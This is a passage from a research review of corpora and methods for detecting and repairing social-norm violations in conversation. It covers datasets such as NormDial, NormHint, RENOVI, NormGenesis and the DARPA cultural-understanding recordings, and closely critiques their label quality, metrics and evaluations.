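Generated conversations worked poorly as a replacement for hand-written ones but helped a lot when added to them. This may be because the hand-written examples taught the models what the test conversations were like, and the generated ones then gave them many more breaches to learn from. Even so, the models trained on both found only about a third of the breaches.

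The same pattern held for most of the social factors. For social relation, ZH-BERT's F1 score was 53.7 with hand-written training data, 41.0 with generated data and 73.2 with both. Topic was an exception, since models trained only on generated conversations did slightly better than those trained only on hand-written ones.

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether giving a model the social factors of a conversation helps it recognise a breach. GPT-3, which had no training on the corpus, scored 20.6 from the conversation alone and 45.5 when it also received the factors as labelled by people. ZH-BERT rose from 18.8 to 26.3. This is good evidence that the factors carry information that the models had failed to extract from the words. A system that had to predict the factors itself would probably gain less, since GPT-3's F1 score for predicting the social relation was only 44.4.

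### Quarrels first, norms afterwards

Wu and Goldwasser (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, object to how NormDial produces its violations. A model generates a norm, reverses it, and writes a conversation in which someone follows the reversed norm. They argue that the resulting conversations are often contrived or give too little background for a reader to interpret the violation. In real life, few people set out to break a norm. A brother who reads his sister's messages invades her privacy because he wants to find something out. A model instructed to invade someone's privacy starts from the violation and may leave out the reason for it.

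For the NormHint corpus, ChatGPT first invents two characters, with ages, personalities, a relationship, and an account of how they met and how close they are. It then proposes everyday situations for them, and a program discards those that are too similar. Next, ChatGPT writes the conversation from an outline, such as one where the exchange starts cautiously and escalates as boundaries are crossed. After a check that the conversation fits the situation, the model lists the norms that were broken, who broke each one and in which turn, and suggests a better wording.

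The corpus has 1,743 English conversations with 23,423 turns and 5,709 violations, about one for every four turns. The violations vary with the relationship. Parents and children often fail to keep a supportive tone or respect personal space, siblings accuse each other and quarrel over property, and colleagues become unprofessional. These patterns are plausible, but a model generated the conversations, so they are not evidence of how real families and colleagues behave.

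The breaches are also less spontaneous than the description suggests. Wu and Goldwasser prompt the model for situations that will probably lead to a conflict with an awkward or unpleasant ending. When they prompt it to find norms, they ask it to explain why the conversation "did not go well". Although the model no longer has to break a particular norm, it must still write a quarrel and then find fault with both speakers. NormHint is a corpus of arguments, so it is of little use for studying how people keep norms when nothing goes wrong.

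Human judges considered 96 of 100 sampled situations likely for the people involved, and rated NormHint's conversations 4.11 out of 5 for naturalness. Wu and Goldwasser report that NormHint is more natural than NormDial, but they base this on ratings by GPT-4o (4.13 against 3.9). Li and colleagues' own human raters had given the English part of NormDial 4.41. The two groups of human raters can't be compared directly, so their ratings don't show which dataset is more natural. The evidence that NormHint is more varied is stronger. In NormHint, 34% of all two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 26% in NormDial.

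Wu and Goldwasser then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to detect norm violations and tested it on scripts from the television comedy *Friends*. They treated 1,096 remarks as likely violations because each had turned another character's mood from positive to negative. Without this training, the model found 16.33% of them. Training on NormDial lowered this to 15.10%, and training on NormHint raised it to 17.52%.

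The gain from NormHint is about 13 of the 1,096 cases. The test is also weak, because a remark can upset someone without breaking a norm, for example by bringing bad news, and the score doesn't show how many harmless remarks each model flagged. The result casts some doubt on whether NormDial's violations transfer to other dialogue, but it is very weak evidence that NormHint has solved the problem.

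### How far to trust a model's labels

Of the three corpora, only NormDial comes with detailed measurements of both wrong labels and missed cases. Two annotators checked and corrected ChatGPT's labels for 200 conversations in each language, producing reference labels for 2,784 turns, about 9% of the corpus. Precision is the share of ChatGPT's labels of a given kind that were right, and recall is the share of true cases it found.

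| Label | Chinese: precision | Chinese: recall | English: precision | English: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhered | 78.4% | 84.3% | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Not relevant | 94.4% | 80.7% | 95.9% | 68.6% |
| Violated | 53.6% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 98.8% |

Of every 100 English turns that ChatGPT marked as violations, about 51 are real violations, and it missed fewer than one real violation for every 100 it marked. In Chinese, about 54 of every 100 are real, and it missed about nine. Counting violations from these labels would give 1.9 times the true number in English and 1.6 times in Chinese.

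Many of the false alarms were turns that led up to a breach. For example, an employee might mention that a deadline is close and then order a colleague to finish the report by noon. Only the order breaks the norm about polite requests, but ChatGPT tended to flag the remark about the deadline as well. A program trained on such labels to step in when someone breaks a norm would often interrupt before anyone had broken one. It might still serve as an early warning if its users understood it that way.

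The way Li and colleagues asked for the labels may help to explain why ChatGPT missed so few breaches and flagged so many. Their published prompt, which deals with a kept norm, lets ChatGPT choose only between "adhered" and "not relevant". If the prompt for broken norms had the same form, they were in effect telling ChatGPT that there was a breach to find. A program that monitors real conversations gets no such hint. The annotators also started from ChatGPT's answers and may have accepted some doubtful ones.

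For NormHint, human judges accepted 82% of the sampled violations. If that rate holds for the whole corpus, about 1,000 of the 5,709 violations are wrong. The 82% isn't comparable with NormDial's 51% to 54%, because the model in NormHint chose the norm as well as the turn, and could pick whichever norm best fit the violation it reported. The judges saw only the violations that the model had listed, so the number it missed is unknown. The model was told to list only norms whose violation significantly damaged the conversation, so an unmarked turn may still be rude.

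ChatGPT's results are from 2023, but later models still make many mistakes. In *MINDS*, Sahu, Som and colleagues (2025) tested several on recorded bilingual conversations, where violations are rare. Their best system, which used GPT-4o and looked up descriptions of relevant norms, judged correctly whether a turn kept or broke a norm 63.6% of the time. On SocialDial, GPT-4o-mini named the correct category of norm in 58.0% of cases, and their own system did so in 62.0%. Current models are stronger and may do better.

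A model's mistakes may also depend on who is speaking. Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o scenarios of intercultural communication, and half of the scenarios contained a norm violation. Its accuracy varied with the stated age, gender and nationality of the people involved. A detector trained on labels from such a model could learn to judge the same remark differently when the speaker is older or foreign.

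Another approach is to have a model label existing conversations instead of generating new ones. In *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, Pujari and Goldwasser (2024) used language models to write about 110,000 descriptions of norms and violations in about 23,000 Chinese conversations from television, online forums and chats. They expected many of the descriptions to be wrong, so they had other models check them. Graduate students grouped the norms under 35 broader concepts, such as respect for authority, which covered 64% of the descriptions. Using existing conversations avoids contrived violations, at least in the forum and chat text, though television scripts are contrived in their own way. The reliability of the labels remains a separate problem.

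### Training on simulated conversations

Researchers have used the corpora described so far mainly to train and test detectors. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) uses generated conversations to change the values a model expresses. Its method, CLCA, is based on the idea that people learn a culture by imitating others and understanding their intentions.

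Liu and colleagues had two copies of Llama 3.1 70B play characters from China, Germany, Japan, Mexico or the United Kingdom, each with a private goal. They adapted existing scenes to each culture, for instance by moving a meeting from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou, and based new scenes partly on Social Chemistry 101. GPT-4 filtered out poor conversations, leaving only 509 across all five cultures. A model then recorded the intention behind each turn and whether it reflected a cultural expectation. Smaller models learned to continue the conversations and state the intentions.

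To test the result, Liu and colleagues put 44 questions about social values from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to the trained models. The models answered as 1,000 different respondents from each country. For each question, the researchers compared the distribution of the models' answers, P, with that of the real answers, Q:

D(P; Q) = Σ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

The sum runs over the possible answers k, and D is 0 when the distributions are identical. If 80% of people say yes to a question and 20% say no, while a model splits evenly, D is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

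Llama 3.1 8B improved most, with its average falling from 0.601 to 0.511 (lower is closer to the survey). It also predicted 39.7% of individual respondents' answers correctly, up from 31.6%. Most of the other models improved less, and Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse, going from 0.482 to 0.488. Qwen was still closer to the survey than the trained Llama, so the choice of model mattered more than the training.

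Liu and colleagues also trained Llama on other material, to find out what had produced the gain:

| Training data for Llama 3.1 (8B) | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|
| None | 0.601 |
| Conversations about mathematics | 0.582 |
| Conversations about facts from Wikipedia's pages on each culture | 0.601 |
| Role-play about foods, festivals and other cultural facts | 0.613 |
| Simulated social conversations only | 0.570 |
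| Statements of intention only | 0.604 |
| Social conversations and intentions | 0.511 |

Factual knowledge about a culture didn't help, so the gain doesn't come just from mentioning China or Mexico more often. The social conversations alone were only somewhat better than mathematics. Most of the improvement came from combining them with the statements of intention, which is a reason to label generated conversations and not just collect them. But Liu and colleagues used the survey to test only how a model answers questions in someone else's name, not whether it behaves more appropriately in conversation.

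The intentions often state a norm, so they have the same weakness as other labels written by models. Annotators from the five countries accepted 87% of the intentions overall and 79% of those that referred to culture. For German culture, the second figure was only 61%. In one published conversation, a security guard in a Chinese shopping centre offers to escort a tourist to the toilet. The model attributes the offer to the respect that Chinese custom requires towards an older person, but the guard is 35 and the tourist 45, and the guard may just be doing his job.

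## Conversations in which a broken norm is repaired

A repair is what someone says to put a broken norm right. Suppose a flatmate announces at five in the morning that they're about to use the blender. An outside assistant could reword the announcement as "Would it wake anyone if I used the blender?" Or the flatmate could notice the others' faces and say, "Sorry, I forgot how early it is. I'll have a banana instead." Corpora now record both kinds of repair. A prosocial reply, as in ProsocialDialog, comes from another speaker who wants the flatmate to behave better, and the flatmate may ignore it.

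### Rewording by an outside assistant

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RENOVI*, collected 9,258 Chinese conversations and attached a better version to the turns that break a norm. People wrote 512 of the conversations and ChatGPT generated the other 8,746. The norms fall under the five categories of SocialDial, which several of the same researchers had built, plus thanking and leave-taking. Zhan and colleagues have in mind a language model that helps one of the speakers, and they divide its work into four tasks:

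1. **Detect.** Name the category of norm that a turn involves, and decide whether the turn keeps or breaks it.
2. **Rate the impact.** A breach has high impact if it is likely to upset the other person, make them withdraw or damage the relationship. Otherwise its impact is low.
3. **Reword.** Rewrite the turn so that it keeps the norm, or tell the speaker how to comply.
4. **Justify.** Explain the norm and why the new version is better, so that the speaker doesn't repeat the mistake.

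The third task allows for instructions because some breaches come from the speaker's decision rather than the wording. If custom requires someone to accept an invitation, refusing more politely doesn't repair the breach, so the assistant has to suggest accepting.

### Expectancy violation and interaction adaptation

The first two tasks draw on expectancy violations theory, which the communication researcher Judee Burgoon began to develop in the 1970s to explain how people react when someone stands too close to them. People expect certain behaviour from others, partly because of social norms and partly because of what they know about the person and the occasion. When someone noticeably departs from these expectations, the listener's attention shifts from the message to the person, and the listener judges whether the surprise is good or bad. For example, a flatmate who never cleans but suddenly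 scrubs the kitchen violates expectations in a good way. Zhan and colleagues saw no good surprises in their conversations, so they label only bad ones.

In this theory, the seriousness of a violation depends on who commits it, where it happens and how much the norm matters. Zhan and colleagues reduce seriousness to high or low impact. After trying other schemes, they chose two levels to get better agreement between annotators.

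The rewording task draws on a second theory of Burgoon's. *Interaction Adaptation Theory* (Burgoon, 2008) describes how, when and why people adapt to each other's verbal and nonverbal communication. Each person enters a conversation with needs, expectations and wishes about how the other will behave. The theory predicts that people will match behaviour that is better than this and will tend to respond differently to behaviour that is worse, such as by staying calm when the other person is hostile.

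Zhan and colleagues rely mainly on the idea, from interaction adaptation theory, that speakers feel pressure to match each other, and infer that an assistant should respond to a violation by rewording it. This doesn't really follow, because the theory is about how the listener adapts, and a listener who matches a rude remark starts a quarrel. According to *To Match or Not to Match*, the theory favours matching only when the behaviour is positive. A better argument from the same theory is that rewording gives the listener a polite remark, which is safe to match. RENOVI can't be used to test this, because its writers added the reworded remarks to finished conversations and didn't record how the listener would have answered them.

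### The quality of the rewordings

Twenty university lecturers and students familiar with Chinese culture trained for the human-written part, and 15 of them became its writers after an exam. Each received a place, a relationship, a topic and the relevant norms, and wrote a conversation of at least eight turns. The writers then labelled their own conversations, so they knew which turns they had meant to be offensive.

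In one example, a student pays for a classmate's meal in a café. As they leave, the student says that a gentleman always repays his debts and tells the classmate to pay the money back later. In the human-written rewording, the student apologises for having to go and adds, "Let me pay the bill this time. It's my treat." The writer justifies the change by saying that friends in China commonly cover small meals for each other. The new version is more polite, but it turns a loan into a gift, which a student who needed the money back would not want.

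Language models that Zhan and colleagues trained on the corpus had the opposite trouble with this example. The output from one of them, ChatGLM, kept the request for money, added "haha", and included the justification that the new wording avoided an inappropriate focus on money. Another model's version asked the classmate to pay the bill, which reverses who owes what.

For the generated part, ChatGPT wrote and labelled the conversations much as it had for SocialDial, then reworded the turns that broke a norm and justified the changes. In the published example, a woman in a hotel asks her boyfriend how he could have brought such poor snacks. In ChatGPT's rewording, she asks whether she could trouble him to check the quality of the food in advance next time, which sounds too formal for a couple. On average, ChatGPT's rewordings are about 50% longer than the human ones, and its justifications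 are more than twice as long.

Two more people checked the labels in all 512 human-written conversations and in 500 generated ones. Kappa was 0.55 for the category of norm, 0.68 for whether a turn kept or broke it, and 0.59 for impact, all below the usual standard of 0.8. The checkers disagreed on 97 of the human-written conversations (19%) and 186 of the generated ones (37%), and the chief annotator settled these. Nobody checked the other 8,246 generated conversations this way. If the 37% rate applies to them, about 3,000 contain labels that the checkers would have disagreed on. The corpus's published count of violations is also unusable, because the figures for the two parts add up to more than the stated total.

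To compare ChatGPT's repairs with people's, Zhan and colleagues took 100 offending turns from the human-written conversations and had ChatGPT reword and justify them too. Six annotators judged the mixed results:

| Judgment | Human-written | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The rewording resolves the violation | 96% | 87% |
| The justification explains what was wrong | 95% | 90% |
| The justification explains why the rewording helps | 88% | 82% |

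ChatGPT's rewordings failed about three times as often as people's (13% against 4%), a gap that Zhan and colleagues call small. ChatGPT also had an easier task than a live assistant would, because it was told that each turn broke a norm. The annotators didn't rate whether a rewording preserved the speaker's meaning, so "It's my treat" could be rated a complete success.

### Detection with human and generated data

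Zhan and colleagues then trained two small Chinese language models on about 300 human-written conversations, on all the generated ones, or on both. They tested the models on other human-written conversations. The scores are F1, out of 100:

| Task | Model | Human-written only | Generated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of norm | BERT | 51.4 | 27.9 | 59.7 |
| Category of norm | RoBERTa | 51.8 | 39.6 | 60.6 |
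| Kept or broken | BERT | 59.3 | 58.8 | 69.7 |
| Kept or broken | RoBERTa | 66.3 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| High or low impact | BERT | 71.8 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| High or low impact | RoBERTa | 76.4 | 68.9 | 78.3 |

Generated conversations alone never did better than human-written ones, although there were nearly 30 times as many of them. For detecting violations, thousands of generated conversations were about as useful as 300 human-written ones.

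Zhan and colleagues conclude that mixing the two improves detection. The evidence is good for the category of norm, where both models gained more than eight points. It is weaker for deciding whether a turn breaks the norm, because BERT gained ten points but RoBERTa, which started out better, gained only about one. The mixture made BERT slightly worse at judging impact. The test set had only about 150 conversations, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

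GPT-3.5, with no training on the corpus, scored 45.9 on categories and 59.4 on violations. All of these models are old, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do.

### A live assistant

In *SADAS*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2024) built a working version of the assistant for two people who share neither a language nor a culture. An English speaker wears a HoloLens 2, a Microsoft headset that displays text in the wearer's field of view, and talks to a Mandarin speaker. The system transcribes and translates each remark, then checks it for a broken norm. If the breach is rated low-impact, the system sends the reworded version to the listener without asking the wearer. If it is rated high-impact, the system shows the wearer the plain translation, the rewording and the justification, and lets the wearer choose which version to send.

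This leaves the speaker in control of the remarks that matter most and avoids constant interruptions. But neither person knows about the smaller changes, because the speaker can't follow the Mandarin and the listener never hears the plain translation. If the system rated the café remark as low-impact, the student could give away the price of a meal without finding out.

Hua and colleagues tried the system in 40 role-played conversations of about 30 turns each. It flagged 25 low-impact and 117 high-impact breaches, and the wearers chose the rewording for 56 of the 117 (48%). They were supposed to choose it only if it was culturally more appropriate and kept their meaning, so the 61 rejections could be false alarms, clumsy rewordings or changes of meaning. The study doesn't separate these or count the breaches the system missed. Using the wearer as the judge is also a problem, because someone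 who can tell which version suits Chinese custom better has little need for the assistant.

The system was also slow. It took an average of 1.5 seconds when it changed nothing and 6.7 seconds when it reworded a low-impact breach, which is a long silence in a conversation.

Hua and colleagues say they trained the system on SocialDial and a small corpus of their own. However, their scores for rating impact and for rewording are identical to RENOVI's, so those parts probably came from the RENOVI experiments. They also say the norms in SocialDial apply across languages and cultures, but if that were true, the English speaker would already know them.

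### Speakers who repair their own breaches

For NormGenesis (2025), Hong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 10,800 conversations in English, Chinese and Korean, with 1,200 for each combination of language and type of interaction. In one of the three types, the speakers keep the norm, and in another, someone breaks it and doesn't repair the breach. In the new type, "violation-to-resolution", the conversation continues until the speaker who broke the norm has repaired the breach.

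The twelve categories of norm are NormDial's ten plus empathy and respect. Each has ten norms per language. A language model wrote the Korean norms from South Korean answers to the World Values Survey. For English and Chinese, it adapted NormDial's norms to match the Korean ones. One result is an American norm that people don't need to bow to their elders when they apologise. This is true, but few Americans would think to say it, and it is hard to imagine how an American could break it.

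Hong and colleagues correct the material before GPT-4.1 writes any dialogue, in a process they call exemplar-based refinement:

1. For each norm, the model writes ten short scenarios and expands each into a situation of three to five sentences.
2. An expert rewrites one scenario and its situation to serve as the exemplar, or model answer.
3. GPT-4.1 rewrites the other nine in the same style.
4. The model scores the new versions and revises them again if necessary.

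Items needed an average of 1.2 rounds of revision. This takes little of an expert's time, since each correction affects ten conversations. On a five-point scale, the language score rose from 3.59 to 4.91 in Korean and from 3.60 to 4.93 in Chinese. But some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the process uses the same kind of score to decide when to stop revising.

Every turn then gets a label for whether it keeps the norm, breaks it or is not relevant, with a short explanation. It also gets one of eleven reaction labels: acknowledgment, agreement, disagreement, apology, thanks, empathy, justification, suggestion, question, criticism, or none of these. Hong and colleagues say the reaction covers both intent and emotional state, but there is no separate label for emotion. Most of the labels describe what a speaker is doing, and only empathy comes close to a feeling. Researchers can use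 the labels to find an apology, but not to tell whether the other person is still hurt afterwards.

In one English example, a student, Alex, interrupts Dr. Patel in a seminar. GPT-4.1 labels the interruption as a violation and a disagreement. Dr. Patel objects that she hadn't finished (criticism), Alex says sorry (apology), and she asks that everyone get the chance to finish their thoughts (suggestion). Alex apologises twice more before she says "No worries" (empathy). Dr. Patel's suggestion is much like a prosocial reply, since it corrects Alex's conduct, and Alex's response is the repair. ProsocialDialog has plenty of such corrections but few repairs, because its problematic speaker seldom gives in. One flaw in the example is that its assigned norm, about bowing and sincere apologies, has nothing to do with interrupting.

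A Chinese example shows why a turn needs both kinds of label. Zhang Qiang arrives late for a meeting and blames the traffic and the rain. This justification breaks the norm against making excuses to a superior. He repairs the breach by admitting that he planned badly and offering to write up the minutes. If an English speaker mentioned the traffic, it might help make up for the lateness rather than make it worse.

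Hong and colleagues also counted the strategies in the repaired conversations:

| Strategy | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 98.7% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Explanation | 91.1% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Empathy | 90.6% | 62.0% | 89.2% |
| Compensation | 82.8% | 79.3% | 72.4% |
| Humour | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.0% |

The most common order in English was explanation, apology, then compensation; in Chinese it was apology, explanation, then compensation; and in Korean it was empathy, apology, then explanation. Each accounted for about a third of the conversations in its language. These differences, which Hong and colleagues treat as insights into the three cultures, are better evidence of how GPT-4.1 portrays those cultures, especially since experts had shown it how speakers of each language ought to behave. Real people often refuse to apologise, or make a joke and change the subject.

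Comparing generated repairs with real ones would help to settle this. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), a study of cyberbullying in generated and authentic dialogues, measures the share of messages from each role that contain an apology or a defence:

P(repair | r) = (N_apology,r + N_defence,r) / N_r

Here r is a role and N_r is the number of messages from people in that role. If a role has 50 messages, with 4 apologies and 6 defences, the result is (4 + 6)/50 = 0.2. Counting apologies and defences separately would suit NormGenesis better, because Zhang Qiang's defence of his lateness was the breach and his apology was the repair.

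### Human and model evaluations

Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the conversations on six qualities, from 1 to 5. They also recruited six graduate students, four of them native speakers of Korean and two of Chinese. Nobody did the same for English. The scores for social appropriateness were:

| Language and judge | Norm kept | Broken and repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, GPT-4o | 4.71 | 3.82 | 1.61 |
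| Korean, four people | 4.50 | 4.38 | 1.38 |
| Chinese, GPT-4o | 4.98 | 3.53 | 1.22 |
| Chinese, two people | 4.75 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| English, GPT-4o | 4.98 | 3.24 | 1.19 |

The human judges and GPT-4o disagreed about repaired breaches, the main subject of the new corpus. The judges thought a conversation with a repaired breach was almost as appropriate as one without a breach, while GPT-4o scored it 0.9 points lower in Korean, 1.5 in Chinese and 1.7 in English. Hong and colleagues report correlations between the human and model scores of 0.93 for Korean and 0.95 for Chinese, and conclude that the automatic grading is reliable. Much of that correlation probably comes from the unrepaired breaches, which both the judges and GPT-4o scored lower.

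The human scores may also rest on very little data. Hong and colleagues say they sampled 100 conversations of each type, but all 36 human averages they report are exact multiples of 0.125. Averages of eight ratings would show this pattern, but averages of several hundred almost certainly would not.

GPT-4o's scores also need caution because GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, and both models come from OpenAI. Related models may well have similar biases about what sounds natural or how a Korean employee apologises, in which case GPT-4o will miss GPT-4.1's mistakes. GPT-4o gave the Korean repairs a perfect 5 for relevance, emotional tone and fit with the scenario, whereas the human raters gave them between 4.5 and 4.75. The English repairs have no human ratings to compare with GPT-4o's.

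Hong and colleagues also tested whether training on the corpus improves a chatbot. They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on NormDial and another on an equal amount of NormGenesis, then had both continue 100 conversations from ProsocialDialog. Human judges preferred the copy trained on NormGenesis in 82% of cases, which Hong and colleagues credit to the repairs. But that copy was trained on all three types of conversation, and GPT-4.1, which generated NormGenesis, writes much better than the 2023 version of ChatGPT that generated NormDial. A fairer test would compare copies trained on NormGenesis with and without its repairs. ProsocialDialog is also in English, and the only judges Hong and colleagues describe are the Korean and Chinese speakers.

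*SCENE* (2026) tests whether a language model can work out for itself that it has broken a norm, whereas in all these corpora someone has already decided which turn is the breach. The model joins a group chat with a norm it hasn't been told about, such as answering simple factual questions in a single line. When it breaks the norm, the others react, sometimes only by ignoring it. In one episode, Claude Opus 4.7 broke the single-line norm, was ignored, and corrected itself. In another, a weaker model carried on as before. In a third, the model never broke the norm because its usual style already fit, so following a norm doesn't always show that a model has noticed it.

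## Norms labelled in recorded human conversation

People who label recorded conversations have to work with what the speakers did, whereas a language model can write as many broken norms as a researcher asks for. Much of this labelling was done for Computational Cultural Understanding, a 36-month DARPA programme to build software that helps a person who speaks only one language deal with someone from another culture.

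### The DARPA recordings

The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) supplied and labelled text, audio and video in Mandarin, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. The sources include chats, online forums and Twitter posts. Pujari and Goldwasser, who used the Mandarin text, report that it contains 6,763 conversations with 98,821 turns.

In this programme, a "norm" is a type of social act, not a rule of thumb. *CLUE* (Wu, Wu and Goldwasser, 2026) lists ten types: apologising, criticising, greeting, requesting, persuading, thanking, taking leave, expressing admiration, closing a deal and refusing a request. (NormDial started from a similar LDC list.) A labeller marks where the act occurs and whether the speaker met the expectations that go with it.

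A label such as "request, violated" is easy to count, but it doesn't specify the rule that the speaker broke. The ten types also leave out some kinds of remark, such as announcements, so a flatmate who says "I'm putting the blender on" at five in the morning may get no label.

### Norms, emotions and turning points

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the software that the programme's research teams built. Tong, Fiscus and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Cultural Understanding Program Evaluation Plan for Eval3*, set out the format for the test of January 2025. For every norm it finds, a system gives the type, the start and end, and a status. Their sample output for one recording looks like this:

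| Norm | Start (seconds) | End (seconds) | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 12.5 | 40.8 | adhere | 0.75 |
| 102 | 50.2 | 75.4 | adhere | 0.60 |
| 500 | 88.9 | 99.7 | violate | 0.60 |

The score is the logarithm of the odds that the norm is present (the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it isn't). If the logarithm is natural, a score of 0.75 means odds of about two to one. The score covers only the presence of the norm, so a system that detects a request with high confidence has no way to report uncertainty about whether the request was rude.

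Three people independently label the emotion in each segment, choosing from joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. They also rate valence (how negative or positive the feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is), each from 1 to 1,000. The ratings don't depend on the emotion labels, so a segment can be rated strongly negative without being labelled with any of the eight emotions. NIST rescales the ratings before comparing them, so the comparison depends more on whether a system's ratings rise and fall with people's than on how people use the scale.

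Labellers also mark change points, where a shift in norms or emotions could help or harm the conversation's outcome. Systems have to find these points and rate each as positive or negative, with a strength from 1 to 4. RENOVI's impact label applies only to broken norms, whereas a change point can also be an apology that rescues a negotiation. Because labellers mark change points separately from norms, researchers who want to know which violation harmed a conversation have to match the two by time.

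### Known and hidden norms

DARPA wanted systems that could learn the norms of a culture nobody had described to them, so NIST tested discovery as well as detection:

1. LDC gives the teams practice data with labels for the "known" norms. The data also contains "hidden" norms, whose names and labels LDC withholds.
2. Each team's system looks for further norms. The team can submit definitions of up to five of them for checking.
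3. The systems process the test data.
4. LDC reveals the hidden norms, and each team states which of its system's discoveries correspond to them.
5. People check a selection of the output and decide whether each reported norm is really there.

Under its earlier plan, *Phase 1 Evaluation Plan for Computational Cultural Understanding Program* (Fiscus, Tong and colleagues, 2023), NIST instead compared the output with an answer key that labellers had prepared, and did not score whether a norm was kept or broken. By 2025 it scored this too, and relied mainly on checking the output. An answer key can't include a norm that a system is the first to notice, and it counts a correct finding as an error if the labellers missed it. Checking the output avoids both problems.

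Checking measures precision but not recall, so a system that reports ten obvious thank-yous and ignores everything else can score 100%. To limit this problem, LDC also labelled a very small part of the test data in full for known and hidden norms. Step 4 is also lenient because teams match their discoveries to the hidden norms after seeing the answers. NIST ignores any discovery they leave unmatched, so a system could propose dozens of worthless norms without losing points.

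NIST also planned a live test of the finished assistants. Two people who don't share a language work through a scenario with a goal, helped by a human cultural interpreter, by machine translation alone, or by machine translation plus the assistant. An observer judges how fully they completed the task. This measures usefulness better than comparison with any label, since an assistant that detects norms accurately may still hinder the conversation.

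### Access and published results

LDC sent the data to the teams in the programme and appears not to have released it more widely. Its public catalogue had no heading for the programme in 2026, and LDC (2025) did not list the data among the releases expected in 2025. NIST planned to post each team's scores in that team's own online folder, and no official table of results appears to be public. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from DARPA-funded researchers reporting on their own methods, and outsiders can't easily check it.

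In an early example, *NormMark*, Moghimifar, Qu and colleagues (2023) used 13,074 Mandarin segments from text, audio and video, and trained a model to assign each segment one of seven norm types or none. The model assumes that one norm makes another more or less likely, for example when a request follows a segment containing a request and a criticism. It reached an F1 score of 44.2 out of 100, compared with 39.5 without the link to earlier segments and 33.6 for GPT-3. The researchers turned the audio and video into text first, so the model's input left out cues such as a sarcastic tone or a missing bow.

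Wu and colleagues provide much newer results. They trained Qwen3.5, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 2,568 examples from Mandarin instant messages. Their method, CLUE, rewards the model for correct answers and for drawing new conclusions from lines it quotes from the conversation. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each label according to how common the label is:

| Task | Qwen3.5 (9B) | With CLUE | Qwen3.8 (27B) |
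|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, Mandarin | 43.46 | 64.83 | 50.95 |
| Type of act, Mandarin | 69.14 | 73.81 | 72.57 |
| Norm kept or broken, Mandarin | 89.34 | 98.15 | 97.05 |
| Emotion, Japanese | 45.55 | 66.47 | 54.79 |

The Japanese result is striking because the training examples were all in Mandarin, but the same programme labelled both languages with the same eight emotions. CLUE gained only about three points on emotions in English and Chinese television dialogue, which other researchers had labelled. Much of what the model learned may be how LDC's labellers use their categories.

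The 98.15 for broken norms looks like almost perfect detection, but it is more likely that the trained model almost never reported a violation. Suppose that a share p of the turns keep the norm and a program answers "adhere" every time. Its F1 is 2p / (1 + p) for kept norms and 0 for broken ones, so its weighted F1 is

F = 2p² / (1 + p)

If 15 of the 1,212 test turns were violations, p would be 0.9876 and F would be 98.15%, exactly the score that Wu and colleagues report. Their other figures fit this explanation. The model averaged 98.15 over three runs with no variation, even though it generates its answers partly at random. CLUE beat a version trained only for correct answers by 0.16 points on weighted F1 but by 0.08 on the plain average of the two labels' scores, as one would expect if the score for violations hadn't changed.

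### MINDS

Sahu and colleagues, also funded by DARPA, recorded 31 two-person sessions for MINDS. In each session, one person spoke only Mandarin (16 sessions) or Spanish (15), and the other replied in English. Twelve Mandarin speakers and 22 Spanish speakers took part, and no pair met twice. The small corpus contains 835 utterances.

Eleven annotators, five for Mandarin and six for Spanish, labelled each turn with one or more norm types and gave each type a status. Their list of norms resembles LDC's but adds asking for information, disagreeing and granting a request. In one session a speaker says, "I want the junior surgeon who performed the operation to be fired." The annotators marked this turn as following the norm for requests and breaking the norm for criticism, and a single label would have recorded only one of these judgments.

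Every turn has labels from at least one annotator, and many have labels from two or more. Sahu and colleagues describe agreement as high in several sessions but give no kappa values.

Violations were infrequent in both languages and concentrated in criticism and disagreement. This is plausible, since criticism is more likely to offend than thanks. Sahu and colleagues describe the corpus as having a balance of kept and broken norms, which contradicts their own finding. They also say culture explains differences between the languages, such as more persuasion in the Mandarin sessions and more thanks in the Spanish ones. With so few speakers, the scenarios or a few talkative people could easily account for these differences.

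Their detection method, Norm-RAG, gives a language model relevant passages from a document that defines the norms:

1. A program divides the document where neighbouring sentences stop resembling each other, so that each passage covers roughly one norm.
2. A language model describes each passage, and the conversation so far, under four headings: what the speaker is trying to do, how the speakers relate to each other, what features the language has, and what in the situation matters.
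3. The program compares the descriptions heading by heading, averages the four similarities and retrieves the closest passages. A language model then ranks them.
4. The model labels the latest utterance and writes a note about the conversation to help with the next one.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Where Sahu and colleagues tested a model in more than one way without Norm-RAG, it shows the better result:

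| Model | Norm type: without → with | Status: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.6 → 70.4 | 57.2 → 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57.4 → 64.4 | 45.4 → 54.4 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 62.3 → 67.9 | 57.1 → 60.2 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 67.8 → 69.1 | 61.6 → 60.2 |

Norm-RAG helped most of the models, with the largest gain for Llama. The gain for GPT-4o is less certain because Sahu and colleagues label the comparison model GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker, so the improvement may come partly from the stronger model. All four models are now well behind the best available.

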